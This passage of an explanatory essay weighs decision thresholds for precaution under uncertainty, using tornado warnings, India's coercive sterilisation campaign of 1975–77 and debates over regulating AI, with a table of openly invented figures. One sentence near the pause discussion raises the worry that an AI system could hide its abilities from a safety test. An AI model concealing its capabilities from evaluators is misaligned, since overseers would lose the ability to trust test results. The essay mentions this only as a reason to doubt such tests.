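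If false alarms do make people less likely to respond to later warnings, the decision threshold should be higher. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm in wasted effort and another 4 in lost trust, while a miss still does 99. The threshold then rises from 1 to 4.8 per cent. The tornado research doesn't settle whether the loss of trust is large or close to zero.

### Population alarm and sterilisation in India

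Some responses to an alarm do far more harm than an hour in a storm shelter. By the mid-1970s, India's population was growing faster because death rates had fallen more than birth rates, and according to EBSCO, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and other leaders were considering drastic measures. According to Confluence, a New York University journal, the United Nations, the World Bank and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations had helped shape population policy. In June 1975 Gandhi declared a state of emergency that lasted 21 months, and her son Sanjay made sterilisation one of his main causes.

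Sanjay Gandhi ordered officials to set extreme targets. Officials took people from their homes, fields, railway stations and cinemas to sterilisation camps, according to Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation*, which puts the total for 1976–77 at 8.1 million sterilisations, three times as many as the year before. *The Emergency and politics of the body* (Aiyar, 2025) reports more than 1.7 million in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade. Most were vasectomies, and many were coerced, according to The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025). Poor people and lower castes suffered most.

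Fear of overpopulation provided the justification for the sterilisation campaign. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* quotes the historian Ramachandra Guha, who wrote that everyone thought family planning "vital if the nation hoped to survive, let alone prosper". But fear was not the only cause. Aiyar connects the campaign with Sanjay Gandhi's need to consolidate power, and the emergency had suspended the rights that might have protected people.

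Being too sure of a disaster makes such measures look reasonable. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm and a measure would prevent it entirely, someone who is 95 per cent sure of the disaster will accept any measure that does less than 95 units of harm, while someone who is 10 per cent sure will accept only a measure that does less than 10. People who believed forecasts as confident as Paul Ehrlich's could therefore tolerate almost any measure.

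The campaign may also have damaged trust for decades. When polio spread across northern India in 2002, some people reportedly suspected that the vaccine was a secret way to sterilise children. Renk (2022) notes the parallel with the emergency.

### The costs of being wrong about AI

People who disagree about AI often disagree about the harm from being wrong as well as the probabilities. The investor Marc Andreessen declared in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths.

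Other critics worry that strict controls would concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting advanced AI to a few organisations would do this and make society more fragile. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, and that attempts to prevent other disasters could help create one.

For those most worried about AI, such as Yudkowsky, the main danger of too little caution is extinction, which nobody could reverse. A country that regulates AI too strictly can change the law later. But caution can also lead to irreversible losses, since people who die during a delay can't be brought back, and the dictatorship Caplan describes might never fall.

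To compare possible measures, we also have to allow for how well they work. If a measure costs *C* and prevents a share *e* of a loss *L*, it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

The figures below are invented, and set the loss from an AI catastrophe at 10,000.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
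| A one-year pause | 60 | 20% | 3% |
| A permanent ban enforced by worldwide surveillance | 3,000 | 60% | 50% |

With these figures, everyone who puts the probability between 0.1 and 10 per cent should accept the tests and reject the ban. Their disagreement about the probability matters only for deciding on the pause.

They might agree even on that if they could end the pause early. Suppose the pause costs 5 a month, and a reliable test after two months will show whether the danger is real. A false alarm then costs 10 instead of 60, and the threshold falls from 3 to about 0.5 per cent. Similarly, American officials in 1976 could have stockpiled the swine flu vaccine and waited for signs of an epidemic before using it.

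This argument requires a good test and a government that will give up its temporary powers. Sceptics have reason to doubt that the government will do so, and people who fear that an AI system could hide its abilities have reason to doubt the test. Waiting for clearer evidence is also a poor plan if the first clear evidence would be the catastrophe.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

As the possible loss grows, the threshold approaches zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that extinction could prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing its probability by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average.

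Many people distrust this kind of reasoning. Bostrom has also described a mugger who has no weapon but promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward if you hand over your wallet. However unlikely you think this is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing it over seem worthwhile. Also, nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 100 million from one in a trillion. A measure with a tiny chance of preventing extinction may have a similar chance of causing it, or of creating a permanent dictatorship, so the calculation may not even show whether the measure does more good than harm.

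Ignoring all tiny chances has problems too. Somebody would have to choose a cut-off, and it might be reasonable to ignore a risk just below it once, but not if the risk is repeated a million times. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that refusing to let small chances of vast outcomes decide a question leads to conclusions that are harder to accept than letting them decide it.

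The case for taking precautions against AI doesn't have to depend on this dispute. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction means an expected loss of about 8 million people alive today, without counting future generations.
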